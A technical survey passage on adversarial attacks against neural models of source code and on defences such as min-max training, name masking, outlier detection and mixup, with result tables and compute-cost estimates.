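With one transformation, min-max training adds an average of 13.9 points to seq2seq's score and 5.9 to code2seq's. After ordinary training, code2seq does better than seq2seq under attack on all four data sets, but min-max training reverses this on all four. Choosing an architecture by attacking ordinarily trained models would therefore favour code2seq, which benefits less from the defence.

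Part of each gain comes from higher scores on unmodified code, which account for 5.8 of seq2seq's 13.9 points and 1.0 of code2seq's 5.9. The rest, about 8 points for seq2seq and 5 for code2seq, comes from smaller drops under attack. Counting only those smaller drops, seq2seq still gains more than code2seq, but by about 3 points instead of 8.

The paper gives one score per setting and does not report the variation between training runs, so the smallest gain, 2.8 points for code2seq on CodeSearchNet Python, could be partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all eight scores rise, most by much more than 2.8 points.

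### From one transformation to five

Training against one transformation also improves robustness to attacks that apply five. The largest gain in the table is for seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Java, where min-max training raises F1 under the five-step attack from 9.8 to 29.7.

Moving from one transformation to five lowers the scores of the ordinary seq2seq models by another 7.6 points on average, and those of the min-max models by only 3.8. For code2seq the figures are 6.9 and 4.4. In all eight comparisons, the gain from adversarial training is larger against five transformations than against one. We would expect this if the effects of separate transformations roughly add up and training weakens each of them.

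The five-step attack uses the same eight transformations and the same method of choosing words as the training. The result therefore shows that protection extends to new combinations of those transformations, but not whether it extends to transformations absent from training, such as swapping two independent statements.

For the ordinary models, one transformation with a gradient-chosen word does more harm than five transformations with random words in four of the eight cases. After min-max training, this happens in only one case. Training seems to have removed much of the extra harm from a well-chosen word, while multiple edits still do harm. However, gradient masking could produce the same pattern.

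### Why code2seq may gain less

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq gains less because it reads sampled paths through the syntax tree, and one edit can change several of those paths.

As a rough example, suppose a method's tree has 30 leaves, and one variable accounts for four of them. Of the 435 pairs of leaves, 110 include the variable at least once. If all pairs are equally likely to be sampled, renaming the variable changes about 51 of code2seq's 200 paths, or a quarter of its input, although it changes only 13% of the leaves.

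This count fits the conjecture, but the number of changed paths can't fully explain how much an edit lowers F1. A print statement adds about four leaves, which would appear in 126 of the 561 leaf pairs in the enlarged tree, or 22%, slightly less than the share for renaming. Yet adding a print statement lowered the F1 of ordinary code2seq models about four times as much as renaming a local variable did, though some methods have no local variable to rename.

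The conjecture also explains why a model is vulnerable better than it explains why adversarial training helps it less. An edit that changes many paths gives the model a strong signal to learn from, so it isn't obvious that training should help less. Two other features of the experiment may have contributed to the smaller gain. Code2seq received new words half as often as seq2seq, so its adversarial examples were older. It also normally draws new paths at every training step, and a word that does harm in one sample of paths may do less in the next.

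Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Vary the number of affected paths.** Rename variables that occur once, three times or ten times in methods of similar size, and measure the remaining loss after min-max training. If the conjecture is right, the remaining loss should grow with the share of changed paths even when the new word is equally harmful per occurrence.
- **Limit the paths per leaf.** Train a version of code2seq whose sampler lets each leaf appear in only a few paths. Its gain from min-max training should move towards seq2seq's.
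- **Match the refresh interval.** Give code2seq new words every epoch. If its gain rises sharply, old examples were part of the problem.

The published code for *Semantic Robustness of Models on Source Code* would help with a more direct test. It can output code2seq's attention weights, which determine how much each path contributes to each predicted word. Researchers could add up the weight on the changed paths before and after min-max training. If the total stays high and the model keeps making mistakes, it has not learned to discount those paths. For seq2seq, the code computes *integrated gradients*, which estimate each token's contribution to the prediction by adding up gradients between a neutral input and the real one. The two measures are on different scales, so each is better for comparing one model before and after training than for comparing code2seq with seq2seq.

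### Code from other sources and languages

Robustness to an attacker would be more valuable if it also helped models handle ordinary variation in code. In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that robust models did better on unseen data from different sources, but were not clearly better when moved from one programming language to another.

The difference makes sense given the transformations used in training. Code from another source often uses different names for similar things, such as `idx` instead of `i`, and training on renamed variables helps a model handle this. Code in another language has different syntax, and none of the eight transformations turns a Java `for` loop into a Python one, so the training does little to prepare a model for that change.

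But better performance on another source may have causes other than robustness. In the 2020 experiments, min-max training also improved most models on unmodified code from their own source, and a generally better model will tend to do better on other sources too. One could isolate the effect of robustness by comparing a robust model with an ordinary model that has the same F1 on its own source, perhaps because it trained on more data. If the robust model still did better on the other source, its resistance to rewrites would be a more convincing explanation.

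### Type inference with recurrent and graph models

Bielik and Vechev predicted types in JavaScript and TypeScript programs from popular GitHub projects. They compared two recurrent models with three graph models. The recurrent models were an LSTM, which reads the nodes of the syntax tree as a sequence, and DeepTyper, which adds a layer that links variables with the same name. The graph models were a graph convolutional network (GCN), a gated graph neural network (GGNN) and a graph version of the Transformer (GNT).

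The table shows the share of samples for which a model predicts the correct type under every rewrite tried. Each figure is the median of three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.9% (1.3) | 51.9% (1.3) | 7.0 |
| DeepTyper | 52.4% (1.2) | 55.1% (2.6) | 2.7 |
| GCN | 49.1% (1.1) | 49.3% (3.1) | 0.2 |
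| GNT | 47.4% (1.0) | 50.0% (0.5) | 2.6 |
| GGNN | 52.1% (0.4) | 57.9% (1.5) | 5.8 |

The gains for the LSTM and GGNN are several times the spread between runs, so they are very likely real. GNT's gain is smaller but still more than twice the larger of its two standard deviations. Only the changes for DeepTyper and the GCN could be due to chance.

Bielik and Vechev conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough. They attribute this to the models processing the whole program, often hundreds of lines, so that a change anywhere can affect every prediction. This explains why the problem is hard, but not why the models' gains differ so much, since the LSTM also reads the whole program and gained the most. The LSTM also started with the lowest score, which left it more room to improve.

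Their remedy combines adversarial training with representation refinement, which deletes the graph edges that a prediction doesn't need, and with a chain of models that each handle some of the predictions. The chain works as follows:

1. Train a model that may decline to answer, and use its confident predictions to find the edges it needs.
2. Delete the other edges and train the model adversarially on the smaller graphs. Repeat the refinement until the graphs stop shrinking.
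3. Write the model's confident predictions into the programs as extra information, and remove those samples from the training data.
4. Train the next model on the samples that are left, and continue until a new model can't answer any of them confidently.
5. Train one last model that must answer everything the others declined.

The annotations in step 3 can make later predictions easier. In `v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, one model can predict from the call alone that `parseInt` returns a number. The next model can learn that `v` has the same type as the right-hand side, without relying on the name `v`, which an attacker can change.

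The full method raises GGNN's robustness to 67.0%, compared with 52.1% after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. It raises GNT's to 62.3%, compared with 47.4% and 50.0%. Both models gain 14.9 points over ordinary training, but adversarial training alone accounts for only 5.8 of those points for GGNN and 2.6 for GNT. The main results introduce refinement and the chain at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Without its last model, the chain has the near-perfect robustness described earlier but makes predictions in only about 30% of cases.

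### Retraining on MHM and CARROT examples

The gains from MHM and CARROT come from models trained on fixed or nearly fixed adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 MHM examples to a training set of about 39,000 programs. They then ran MHM again on the retrained models instead of reusing the old examples.

The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% for the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% for the tree-based classifier. Given the models' clean accuracy, this means robust accuracy rose from about 27% to 50% for the LSTM and from about 8% to 44% for the tree-based classifier. These gains are large given that only one in 20 programs in the training set is adversarial.

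Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added examples break the link between names and labels. For instance, when the training set includes prime-number programs with unrelated names in place of `sushu`, that name predicts the label less reliably, which encourages the model to rely more on what the code does. When they varied the number of added examples from 1,000 to 3,000, robustness tended to rise with the number, but performance fell somewhat beyond a certain point.

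CARROT's training method can refresh its examples, but in the experiments of *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* the refresh interval was 14 epochs and the listed maximum for training was 15. The examples were therefore nearly fixed, so these results provide little evidence about repeated inner search.

The largest reported improvement was for an LSTM classifier, whose estimated robustness rose from 1.4% to 19.4%. Across two models and two tasks, training on CARROT's examples raised robustness to an average of 5.3 times its original level, compared with 3.1 times for MHM's examples. This comparison favours CARROT because its training sets contained two or three times as many adversarial examples and the test used CARROT's own attacks. Averaged over all the attacks in the study, performance under attack rose to between 1.6 and 3.4 times its original level, depending on the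 model and task.

CARROT's examples included both new names and inserted dead statements. This variety seems to matter, because training on either kind alone sometimes failed to protect against the other. In one case, training an LSTM for clone detection on MHM's renamings reduced its performance under the statement attack to 87% of its previous level.

### Why the gains differ so much

The four studies measured different things, and used searches of very different strength.

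| Study | Task and score | Allowed rewrites | Search when testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Method naming, F1 | Eight kinds, one place at a time | 8 candidates for one step, 10 for five steps |
| Bielik and Vechev | Type inference, right under every rewrite | Names, constants and structure, in many places at once | 1,300 random modifications |
| Zhang and colleagues | Classification, attack success rate | Renaming | MHM |
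| *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* | Classification and clone detection, share of robust programs | Renaming and dead statements | Both CARROT attacks |

The task limits how much adversarial training can help. In type inference, the name `radix` may be the best evidence that a parameter is a number. The attacker can rename it along with everything else, and training cannot restore the lost evidence. In the method-naming experiments, each transformation changes at most one existing name, so a model that learns to discount the changed name can still use the others.

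The scores also differ in how they count partial improvement. A method-naming model's F1 rises if training turns a completely wrong name into one with a few correct words, but a type-inference sample counts as a failure if even one of 1,300 rewrites is harmful.

The number of random rewrites tried can hide or exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose training halves the share of rewrites that fool a model on some program, from 10% to 5%. The program's chance of surviving eight tries rises from 43% to 66%, but its chance of surviving 1,300 stays practically zero. If training instead halves the share from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of surviving eight tries barely changes (99.2% to 99.6%), while the chance of surviving 1,300 rises from 27% to 52%.

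The reported gains also depend on how closely testing matches training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their models at $k = 1$ with the same transformations and the same single gradient step as in training. Bielik and Vechev tested theirs with a much larger search than in training, so the models had to withstand many rewrites that the training search was unlikely to have found.

The two LSTM classifiers show that the reported gain can depend heavily on the attack and on how the gain is measured. Both classify programs from the same collection of 104 problems. Against MHM, the first classifier's robust accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, or 1.9 times the original level. Against CARROT's two attacks, the second's rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, or 13.8 times. The second classifier had the larger ratio, but the first gained more percentage points (24 against 18) and ended with a much higher score, against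 a weaker attack.

The ranking of architectures by gain varies between studies. The plain LSTM gained more than any graph model in type inference, and the LSTM-based seq2seq gained more than code2seq in method naming. In the MHM experiments, however, the tree-based classifier gained about 37 points of robust accuracy and the LSTM gained 24.

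## Comparison with cheaper defences

Min-max training needs a slow search, and some of its benefit may come simply from showing the model more rewritten programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested two procedures that need less computation and help separate these effects. Data augmentation pairs each training program with one randomly transformed copy. The second procedure, called *random-word training* here, follows the min-max procedure, including the choice of the most harmful transformation for each batch, but fills the holes with random words. The table shows F1 on CodeSearchNet Java when the attacker applies one transformation with a gradient-chosen word, with gains over the row above in brackets.

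| Training | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Data augmentation | 21.4 (+4.2) | 19.7 (+0.1) |
| Random-word | 30.1 (+8.7) | 23.5 (+3.8) |
| Min-max | 32.8 (+2.7) | 27.5 (+4.0) |

For seq2seq, more than half of the total gain comes from moving from augmentation to random-word training. Code2seq gains almost nothing from augmentation, and about half of its gain comes from using gradient-chosen words.

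Averaged over all four data sets, augmentation adds 3.9 points to seq2seq's score, random-word training adds another 6.7, and gradient-chosen words add another 3.3. For code2seq, the corresponding changes are −0.2, 3.1 and 2.9. But random-word training doesn't always beat augmentation. On java-small, seq2seq scores 27.5 with random-word training and 27.8 with augmentation. When the attacker applies five transformations, the scores are 21.7 and 23.5.

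### More variety or worse cases

The 8.7-point gain is hard to interpret because random-word training differs from augmentation in several ways. Augmentation gives the model one rewrite of each program, apparently the same one in every epoch. Random-word training uses eight sketches per program and presumably fills them with new words at each refresh. It also gives rewritten programs 60% of the weight in the loss (assuming the same $\lambda$ of 0.4), compared with 50% for augmentation. These differences could raise the score even if the procedure picked its transformations at random.

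The scores on unmodified code suggest that more varied training data explains most of the gain for seq2seq. On average, random-word training beats augmentation by 5.4 points on unmodified programs and by 6.7 points under attack, so only 1.3 points come from a smaller drop under attack. The rest come from a better model overall, as we would expect from more varied data. For code2seq, 2.7 of the 3.1 points come from a smaller drop, so choosing the worst transformation may matter more for that model.

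A useful control would keep the eight sketches, the random words and the value of $\lambda$, but pick the transformation for each batch at random. Any advantage of random-word training over this control would come from choosing the worst transformation.

Random and gradient-chosen words can be compared much more directly because the rest of the procedure stays the same. On average, gradient-chosen words don't change seq2seq's score on unmodified code, so their whole benefit is a smaller drop under attack. The next table shows how many F1 points they add over random words, averaged over the four data sets.

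| Attack on the trained model | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation, random word | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Five transformations, random words | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One transformation, gradient-chosen word | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Five transformations, gradient-chosen words | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Using gradient search during training would add little for a tool that only has to handle names chosen by programmers who aren't trying to fool it. It is more useful against an attacker who also searches, though gradient masking could again account for part of the advantage.

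### Six defences for code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared a wider range of defences, some of which don't require retraining. They attacked each version of code2vec with DAMP, which either renamed one variable or added an unused one. In the table, robustness is the share of correct predictions that the attack fails to change or, for the targeted attacks, fails to change to `run`.

| Defence | Clean F1 | Renaming, any error | Renaming, target `run` | Unused variable, any error | Unused variable, target `run` |
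|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 51.52% | 22.83% | 77.63% |
| Mask variable names at test time only | 79.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask variable names in training too | 90.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% | 95.76% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% | 99.98% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% | 56.64% |
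| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56% | 45.78% | 31.13% | 94.55% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98.00 | 3.18% | 40.48% | 20.01% | 94.04% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 98.99 | 2.61% | 32.48% | 19.64% | 68.58% |

Adversarial training cuts the success rate of untargeted renaming from 94% to 31.2%. Yefet and colleagues say on a web page about the work that the rate falls only to around 60%, but the paper's table doesn't support that figure.

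The clean scores cover only methods that the original model named correctly, so the original automatically scores 100, and a retrained model gets no credit for correctly naming methods that the original got wrong. The ordinary model with a vocabulary of 100,000 names loses 1 point by this measure, so perhaps 1 of the 5 points that adversarial training loses comes from retraining itself.

Multiplying clean F1 by robustness roughly estimates the performance that remains when an attacker renames a variable in every program. The result is about 6 points without a defence, 65 with adversarial training, 73 with outlier detection and 90 with masking in both training and use. Masking reduces performance more on ordinary code, so the best choice depends on how often attacks happen. By these figures, masking performs better than adversarial training once the attacker changes more than about 15% of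 the programs, and better than outlier detection above about 30%.

Adversarial fine-tuning does badly on both measures. Its extra training pass leaves out the original programs, which may explain why the model gets worse on ordinary code. Using an unused variable to force the answer `run` is actually easier after this fine-tuning than with no defence.

Limiting the vocabulary replaces rare names with a marker for an unknown word. Yefet and colleagues hoped that the remaining names would have more stable vectors because the model sees them more often in training. But robustness to untargeted renaming hardly changes when the vocabulary is limited to 10,000 names, and it falls when the limit is 50,000 or 100,000, so the attack doesn't depend on rare names.

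### How outlier detection works

Outlier detection checks the input to an already trained model. For each variable, it measures the distance between the vector of its name and the average vector of all the other names and literals in the method. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, it replaces that variable's name with the unknown-word marker. Yefet and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.7, which gave about 75% robustness on validation data with a 2% loss in F1.

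Suppose the other names in a sorting method have an average vector of $(1, 0)$. If the attack uses the name `ttypes`, with a vector of $(3, 2.5)$, its distance from that average is 3.2 and the detector masks it. A name at $(2, 2)$ is only 2.2 away, so the detector does not mask it.

An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore discard any name beyond the threshold and use the next best one. Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees the model but not the detector, so the 74.35% result doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about both. The detector also masks at most one variable. This limit matches DAMP, which changes only one variable, but would leave a second harmful name in place if an attack changed two.

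The detector gives uneven protection even against an uninformed attacker. Yefet and colleagues tested renaming attacks with ten target labels. Outlier detection gave more robustness than adversarial training for six of them, but for `load` it raised robustness only from 55.65% to 60.27%. Adversarial training reached 88.29% on `load`, and its lowest robustness for any target was 78.17%.

Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, extends the idea from unusual names to unusual programs. The method adds unlabelled code from outside the task to the training data and teaches the model to give it a different score, called energy, from code that belongs to the task:

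$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, and $T$ is a constant. With $T = 1$, raw scores of 8 and 1 give an energy of about −8, while scores of 1 and −6 give about −1. The usual confidence is 99.9% in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Energy can therefore flag an unfamiliar program even when the model is confident. Bui reports better resistance to adversarial rewrites, but a well-chosen natural name such as `queue` may not make a program look unfamiliar.

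### When removing names replaces training

Masking protects against renaming because it makes all renamed versions of a program identical before the model sees them. Let $N$ be the step that removes or standardizes the names. If $N(q(x)) = N(x)$ for every allowed renaming $q$, then

$$\max_q L(w, N(q(x)), y) = L(w, N(x), y)$$

The worst-case loss under renaming equals the ordinary loss on the normalized program, so training against renaming adds nothing. This holds only if the normalizer $N$ replaces every name the attacker can change. If an attacker can rename fields, for example, masking local variables isn't enough. The new labels also mustn't depend on the old names, as they would if $N$ numbered the variables in alphabetical order.

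Even a complete normalization doesn't stop structural attacks. Suppose $N$ renames variables by order of appearance, so that `target` in the `contains` method becomes `VAR0` and `i` becomes `VAR1`. If an attacker declares an unused variable at the top of the body, that variable becomes `VAR1` and every `i` becomes `VAR2`. Using the same marker for every variable avoids this shift, but it turns the comparison into `this.items[UNK] == UNK`, and the model can no longer tell the index from the target. The inserted declaration also changes the syntax tree. Masking's 100% robustness to unused variables therefore presumably covers only the choice of the new variable's name.

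Normalization can greatly reduce the computation needed to train against structural rewrites. If $N$ masks strings as well as names, the adversary no longer has to choose a word for any of the eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. With $k = 1$ and fixed positions, the inner search then only has to compare eight versions of each program, without gradients.

Masking discards the information in the names. Masking only at test time lowers code2vec's F1 by about 20 points, because the model learned to rely on names. Masking during training as well reduces the drop to 9.6 points, because the model learns to use other evidence. This is still twice the drop from adversarial training, and it affects every program, including those that nobody attacks.

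The loss is likely to be larger in tasks that depend more on names, such as type inference, where a name like `radix` helps predict the type, and authorship attribution, where naming habits help identify the author. Names of library functions such as `parseInt` are worth keeping, because an attacker usually can't change them without breaking the program. For vulnerability detection, even a small average loss needs checking, since the neutral labels in the experiment described earlier made models miss more vulnerabilities.

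### Contrastive pretraining

*Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) introduced ContraCode, which rewrites programs with compiler-based transformations and which CLAWSAT later extended. In clone detection, RoBERTa, a Transformer without contrastive pretraining, lost accuracy as label-preserving edits such as renaming accumulated, while ContraCode lost less. The reported gains in AUROC, the chance that the model scores a true clone pair above a false one, range from 2% to 46%.

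Jia and colleagues tested both contrastive pretraining and adversarial training on an LSTM for Python code summarization. Pretraining with ContraCode alone raised F1 under attack by 2.8 points, while adversarial training alone, with attacks in every fine-tuning batch, raised it by 6.0. Contrastive pretraining can serve several tasks, but it is a weak substitute for adversarial training when the aim is to resist a particular attack.

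### Mixing programs

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXCODE*, adapted *mixup*, a method from image classification that trains on blends of two examples. MixCode blends an original program with a randomly rewritten version of another:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the programs in numerical form, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 0.9$, the model learns to assign 90% probability to one program's label and 10% to the other's. This may make its predictions change more gradually between programs, but the method doesn't search for harmful rewrites.

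On test programs with random rewrites, MixCode was on average 5.6 points more accurate than ordinary augmentation. Half of the improvement came from two simple models that only count operators and keywords. The average gain for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT was 2.6 points. These tests didn't search for rewrites that would make the models fail.

Dong (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Boosting Source Code Learning*, ran such searches on models trained with several kinds of augmentation. The table gives the success rates of MHM and then ALERT against CodeBERT; lower is better. SenMixup blends the vectors representing two programs just before the classifier.

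| Task | No augmentation | Random rewrites | SenMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem classification | 40.85% / 53.46% | 38.34% / 52.23% | 38.13% / 51.19% |
| Bug detection | 35.21% / 42.51% | 38.89% / 48.78% | 32.24% / 41.13% |
| Authorship attribution | 33.33% / 56.11% | 35.54% / 52.89% | 29.27% / 52.56% |

SenMixup lowered the attack success rate in all 12 comparisons across these tasks and both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but only by an average of 2.2 points. Random rewrites raised it by an average of 0.7 points. SenMixup can't handle clone detection, where the input is a pair of programs.

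Careless augmentation can also make a model much easier to attack. One method Dong tested translates code into French and back as if it were English, which can break the syntax. In bug detection, this method raised the MHM attack's success rate against CodeBERT from 35.21% to 63.63%.

*GenCode* (2024) also tested augmentation methods against the MHM and ALERT attacks. Of the existing methods, only MixCode and one that randomly swaps parts of the code improved robustness. GenCode's augmentation lowered the attack success rate by 8.42% on average compared with no augmentation, and gave the best result in 21 of 24 cases.

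Neither Dong's comparison nor the reported GenCode results include min-max training, so they can't show how much of the same benefit could come from augmentation. SPACE lowered the success rates of both attacks against GraphCodeBERT by about 11 points, but this was on vulnerability detection, which neither set of results covers.

### Choosing a defence

The table lists suggestions for what to try first. The advice to use several random rewrites and to combine normalization with structural training is an inference from the results above, since no experiment here tested either directly.

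| Threat | Model and budget | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differences in coding style | Token-based model, small budget | Several random rewrites per program, with new words each epoch |
| Ordinary differences in coding style | Path-based model, medium budget | Random-word training |
| Renaming only | Names add little to the answer, small budget | Normalize names in training and in use |
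| Renaming and structural rewrites | Names add little to the answer, medium budget | Normalize names, then train on the worst structural rewrite |
| Renaming by an attacker unaware of the defence | Finished model, no retraining | Outlier detection |
| Attacker who searches for harmful names | Names carry much of the answer, large budget | Min-max training |
| Attacker who searches for harmful names | CodeBERT-style classifier, medium budget | SPACE |
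| Attacker who searches for harmful names | CodeBERT-style classifier, small budget | Mixing, with only a small gain expected |

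## What the training costs in compute

Min-max training costs more than the other defences because it has to make program sketches, fill their holes and score the resulting variants. Each weight update also covers two programs, the original and the chosen variant. For $N$ training programs, the average time per epoch is roughly

$$C = N\left(\frac{V a}{E} + \frac{H s\, g}{R} + V f + 2u\right)$$

The first term is the time spent making sketches, where $V$ is the number of variants per program, $a$ is the time to make one sketch, and $E$ is the number of epochs that share the sketches. The second is the time spent filling them, where $H$ is the number of variants with a hole, $s$ is the number of gradient steps per filling, $g$ is the time for one gradient pass, and $R$ is the number of epochs between refreshes. The third is the time spent scoring, where $f$ is the time for one forward pass.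 The last is the time spent updating the weights, where $u$ is the time to train on one program. Ordinary training takes only $Nu$.

Storage grows with $N$ and $V$ too. If a sketch takes 10 kilobytes, eight sketches for each of 150,000 programs take 12 gigabytes. Storing a sketch for every sequence of five transformations would take 49 terabytes.

### The cost relative to ordinary training

A gradient pass for the attack runs the model forward and backward, as a training step does, so $g$ is about equal to $u$. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass alone takes about a third as long. The table uses these values for the eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, seven of which leave a hole. It sets ordinary training to 1 and leaves out the compute for the sketches.

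| Training | Filling | Scoring | Updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data augmentation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Random-word | 0 | 2.7 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Min-max, new words every two epochs (code2seq) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Min-max, new words every epoch (seq2seq) | 7 | 2.7 | 2 | 11.7 |
| Min-max with pairs of transformations, new words every epoch | 63 | 21.3 | 2 | 86.3 |

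Training on single transformations saves by far the most compute. Using stale words saves compute only when the sketches are refilled less often than once per epoch, as they were for code2seq. Refilling them all once per epoch, as for seq2seq, takes as many gradient passes as filling each batch just before the model trains on it, because each program comes up once per epoch either way. Seq2seq's schedule therefore uses older words without reducing the number of passes, although a separate filling step may be easier to program.

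Choosing one transformation for a whole batch does not reduce this count. Drawing two of the eight transformations at random for each batch, and filling and scoring only those, would lower the total to about 4.4, even with new words every time. The search would be weaker, however, because the worst of two transformations is often milder than the worst of eight.

### Measured times for code2seq

Ramakrishnan and colleagues timed their five-step attack on code2seq, with ten variants for each of 20,000 test programs:

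| Step | Time for 200,000 variants | Time per variant |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sketches | 10 minutes | 3 ms |
| Fill the holes by gradient | 120 minutes | 36 ms |
| Evaluate the model | 60 minutes | 18 ms |

Applying the seven transformations that have holes to 150,000 training programs gives 1.05 million sketches to fill. At the measured rate of 100,000 per hour, filling them all once takes about 10.5 hours. Code2seq trained for 20 epochs, with new words filled in every two epochs, so the ten rounds take an estimated 105 hours.

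This estimate is calculated from an evaluation run, not a reported training time. The timed variants contained five transformations each, which makes them longer than training variants with only one. The extra length may have little effect on the time, because code2seq samples 200 paths from a method regardless of its length. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had four V100 graphics processors (GPUs) for their evaluation, but they don't state how many the 120 minutes refer to.

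Scoring could take just as long. Scoring eight variants of each of 150,000 programs over 20 epochs requires 24 million runs of the model, or 120 hours at the measured evaluation rate. That estimate is probably too high, because evaluation also generates a name word by word, while scoring only computes the loss on the correct name.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues cut each data set to 150,000 training programs, probably to reduce computing time. The four full training sets contain about 2.06 million methods. By the same estimate, filling the sketches for these methods ten times would take about 1,440 hours, or 60 days, for code2seq alone, and the study also trained seq2seq models and two kinds of baseline that need rewritten programs. The researchers report that using the smaller training sets had only a minimal effect on the models' performance.

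Making the sketches takes only 5% of the measured time. This is surprising, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the overhead of calling program-analysis tools during training as a main reason for making all sketches in advance. At 3 milliseconds each, remaking all 1.2 million sketches would take about an hour. Doing this at every refresh would add nine hours to the 105, but would let each refresh rename a different variable or put the print statement somewhere else. The paper doesn't specify whether the 10 minutes include converting the rewritten code into tree paths. If they don't, remaking the sketches would take longer.

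The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls for scalable transformation engines for adversarial training. For code2seq, a faster engine would save little unless the filling also became faster.

Avoiding large one-hot inputs could speed up the filling. At 15,000 numbers per word, with 200 paths, two leaves per path and up to five words per leaf, a single method can need 30 million numbers, or 120 megabytes at four bytes each. But the attack only needs scores at the holes. It could get the same scores by looking up the embeddings as usual, taking the gradient with respect to them, and multiplying that gradient by the embedding matrix only at the holes.

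### Renaming against structural changes

In their type-inference experiments, Bielik and Vechev can apply renamings and other word substitutions to the whole training set in 0.1 seconds, while structural changes take 7 seconds. A renaming only replaces numbers in the arrays that the model reads. Structural changes are slower because the software has to turn the arrays back into programs, edit them and convert the result into arrays again.

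The seven-second figure is for a training set of only about 1,000 programs. With 150,000 programs of the same size, the 20 modifications per epoch would take 5.8 hours if they were all structural and 5 minutes if they were all renamings. Over 20 epochs, that would be about 117 hours for structural modifications and less than two for renamings, not counting the time to run the model.

Bielik and Vechev's full method also trains a chain of models one after another, and they note that training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. In their experiments, the chains had seven models for the graph Transformer and eight for GGNN, plus a final model that always gives an answer. After each refinement, they save some time by continuing from the previous stage's weights instead of starting again.

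### Free and fast adversarial training for images

Researchers working on image models faced the same problem earlier. Their standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in several small gradient steps and moves it back within the allowed limits after each one. With $K$ steps per image, training needs about $K + 1$ times as much computation as usual. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step search. That is 6.9 times as long, close to the predicted factor of 8.

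The "free" method computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, with almost no extra computation. To give each image several search steps, it trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$. With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, and accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% after the much slower PGD training.

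Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single gradient step but started it from a random change to the image. This requires one backward pass for the image and another for the weights, so an epoch takes as much compute as two ordinary ones. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy measured under a 50-step attack with ten random restarts. All the runs used the same general techniques for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic.

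| Training | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| One step from a random start | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step from the unchanged image | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start, step too large | 0.00% | 12.1 |

Wong and colleagues say that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, but in this table it is 4.6 points worse. The general techniques saved more time than the simpler search did. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on a different network. The general techniques cut PGD training to 69 minutes, and the simpler search, with one step instead of seven, cut it to 12. Faster arithmetic would also speed up adversarial training of code models, but it speeds up ordinary training too, so the ratios in the cost table would stay about the same.

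The two scores of zero are examples of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model learns to resist the single-step attack but not stronger attacks. This is still a concern for image models, and *SORA* (2026) includes one-step training as a baseline to show whether newer methods overcome it.

The same problem could affect code models. The attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues takes one gradient step from the same placeholder every time, much like the one-step search from an unchanged image, and they tested their models with the same kind of step. A collapse to zero is unlikely because their models also held up against random words, but a partial version of the problem would be hard to detect without a stronger search. Starting from a random word in each hole, instead of the placeholder, would add almost no computation.

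A free version for code could apply one transformation to a batch and train on it several times in a row. Each backward pass would update the weights and provide the gradient at the hole, which would determine the word for the next repetition. This would remove the separate filling passes. But it would provide gradients only for the transformation in use, so it couldn't find the worst of the eight.

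Another idea from vision is closer to the use of stale words in code training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries the changes to each image over from one epoch to the next, whereas free training reuses them only within a batch. For code, a refresh could similarly start from the last harmful word and search for a more harmful one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes YOPO, which saves the gradient at the output of the network's first layer and reuses it for several search steps. This would help less with code if the first layer is the embedding table. Embedding lookup is linear, so with a saved gradient each word's score would stay the same from one step to the next.

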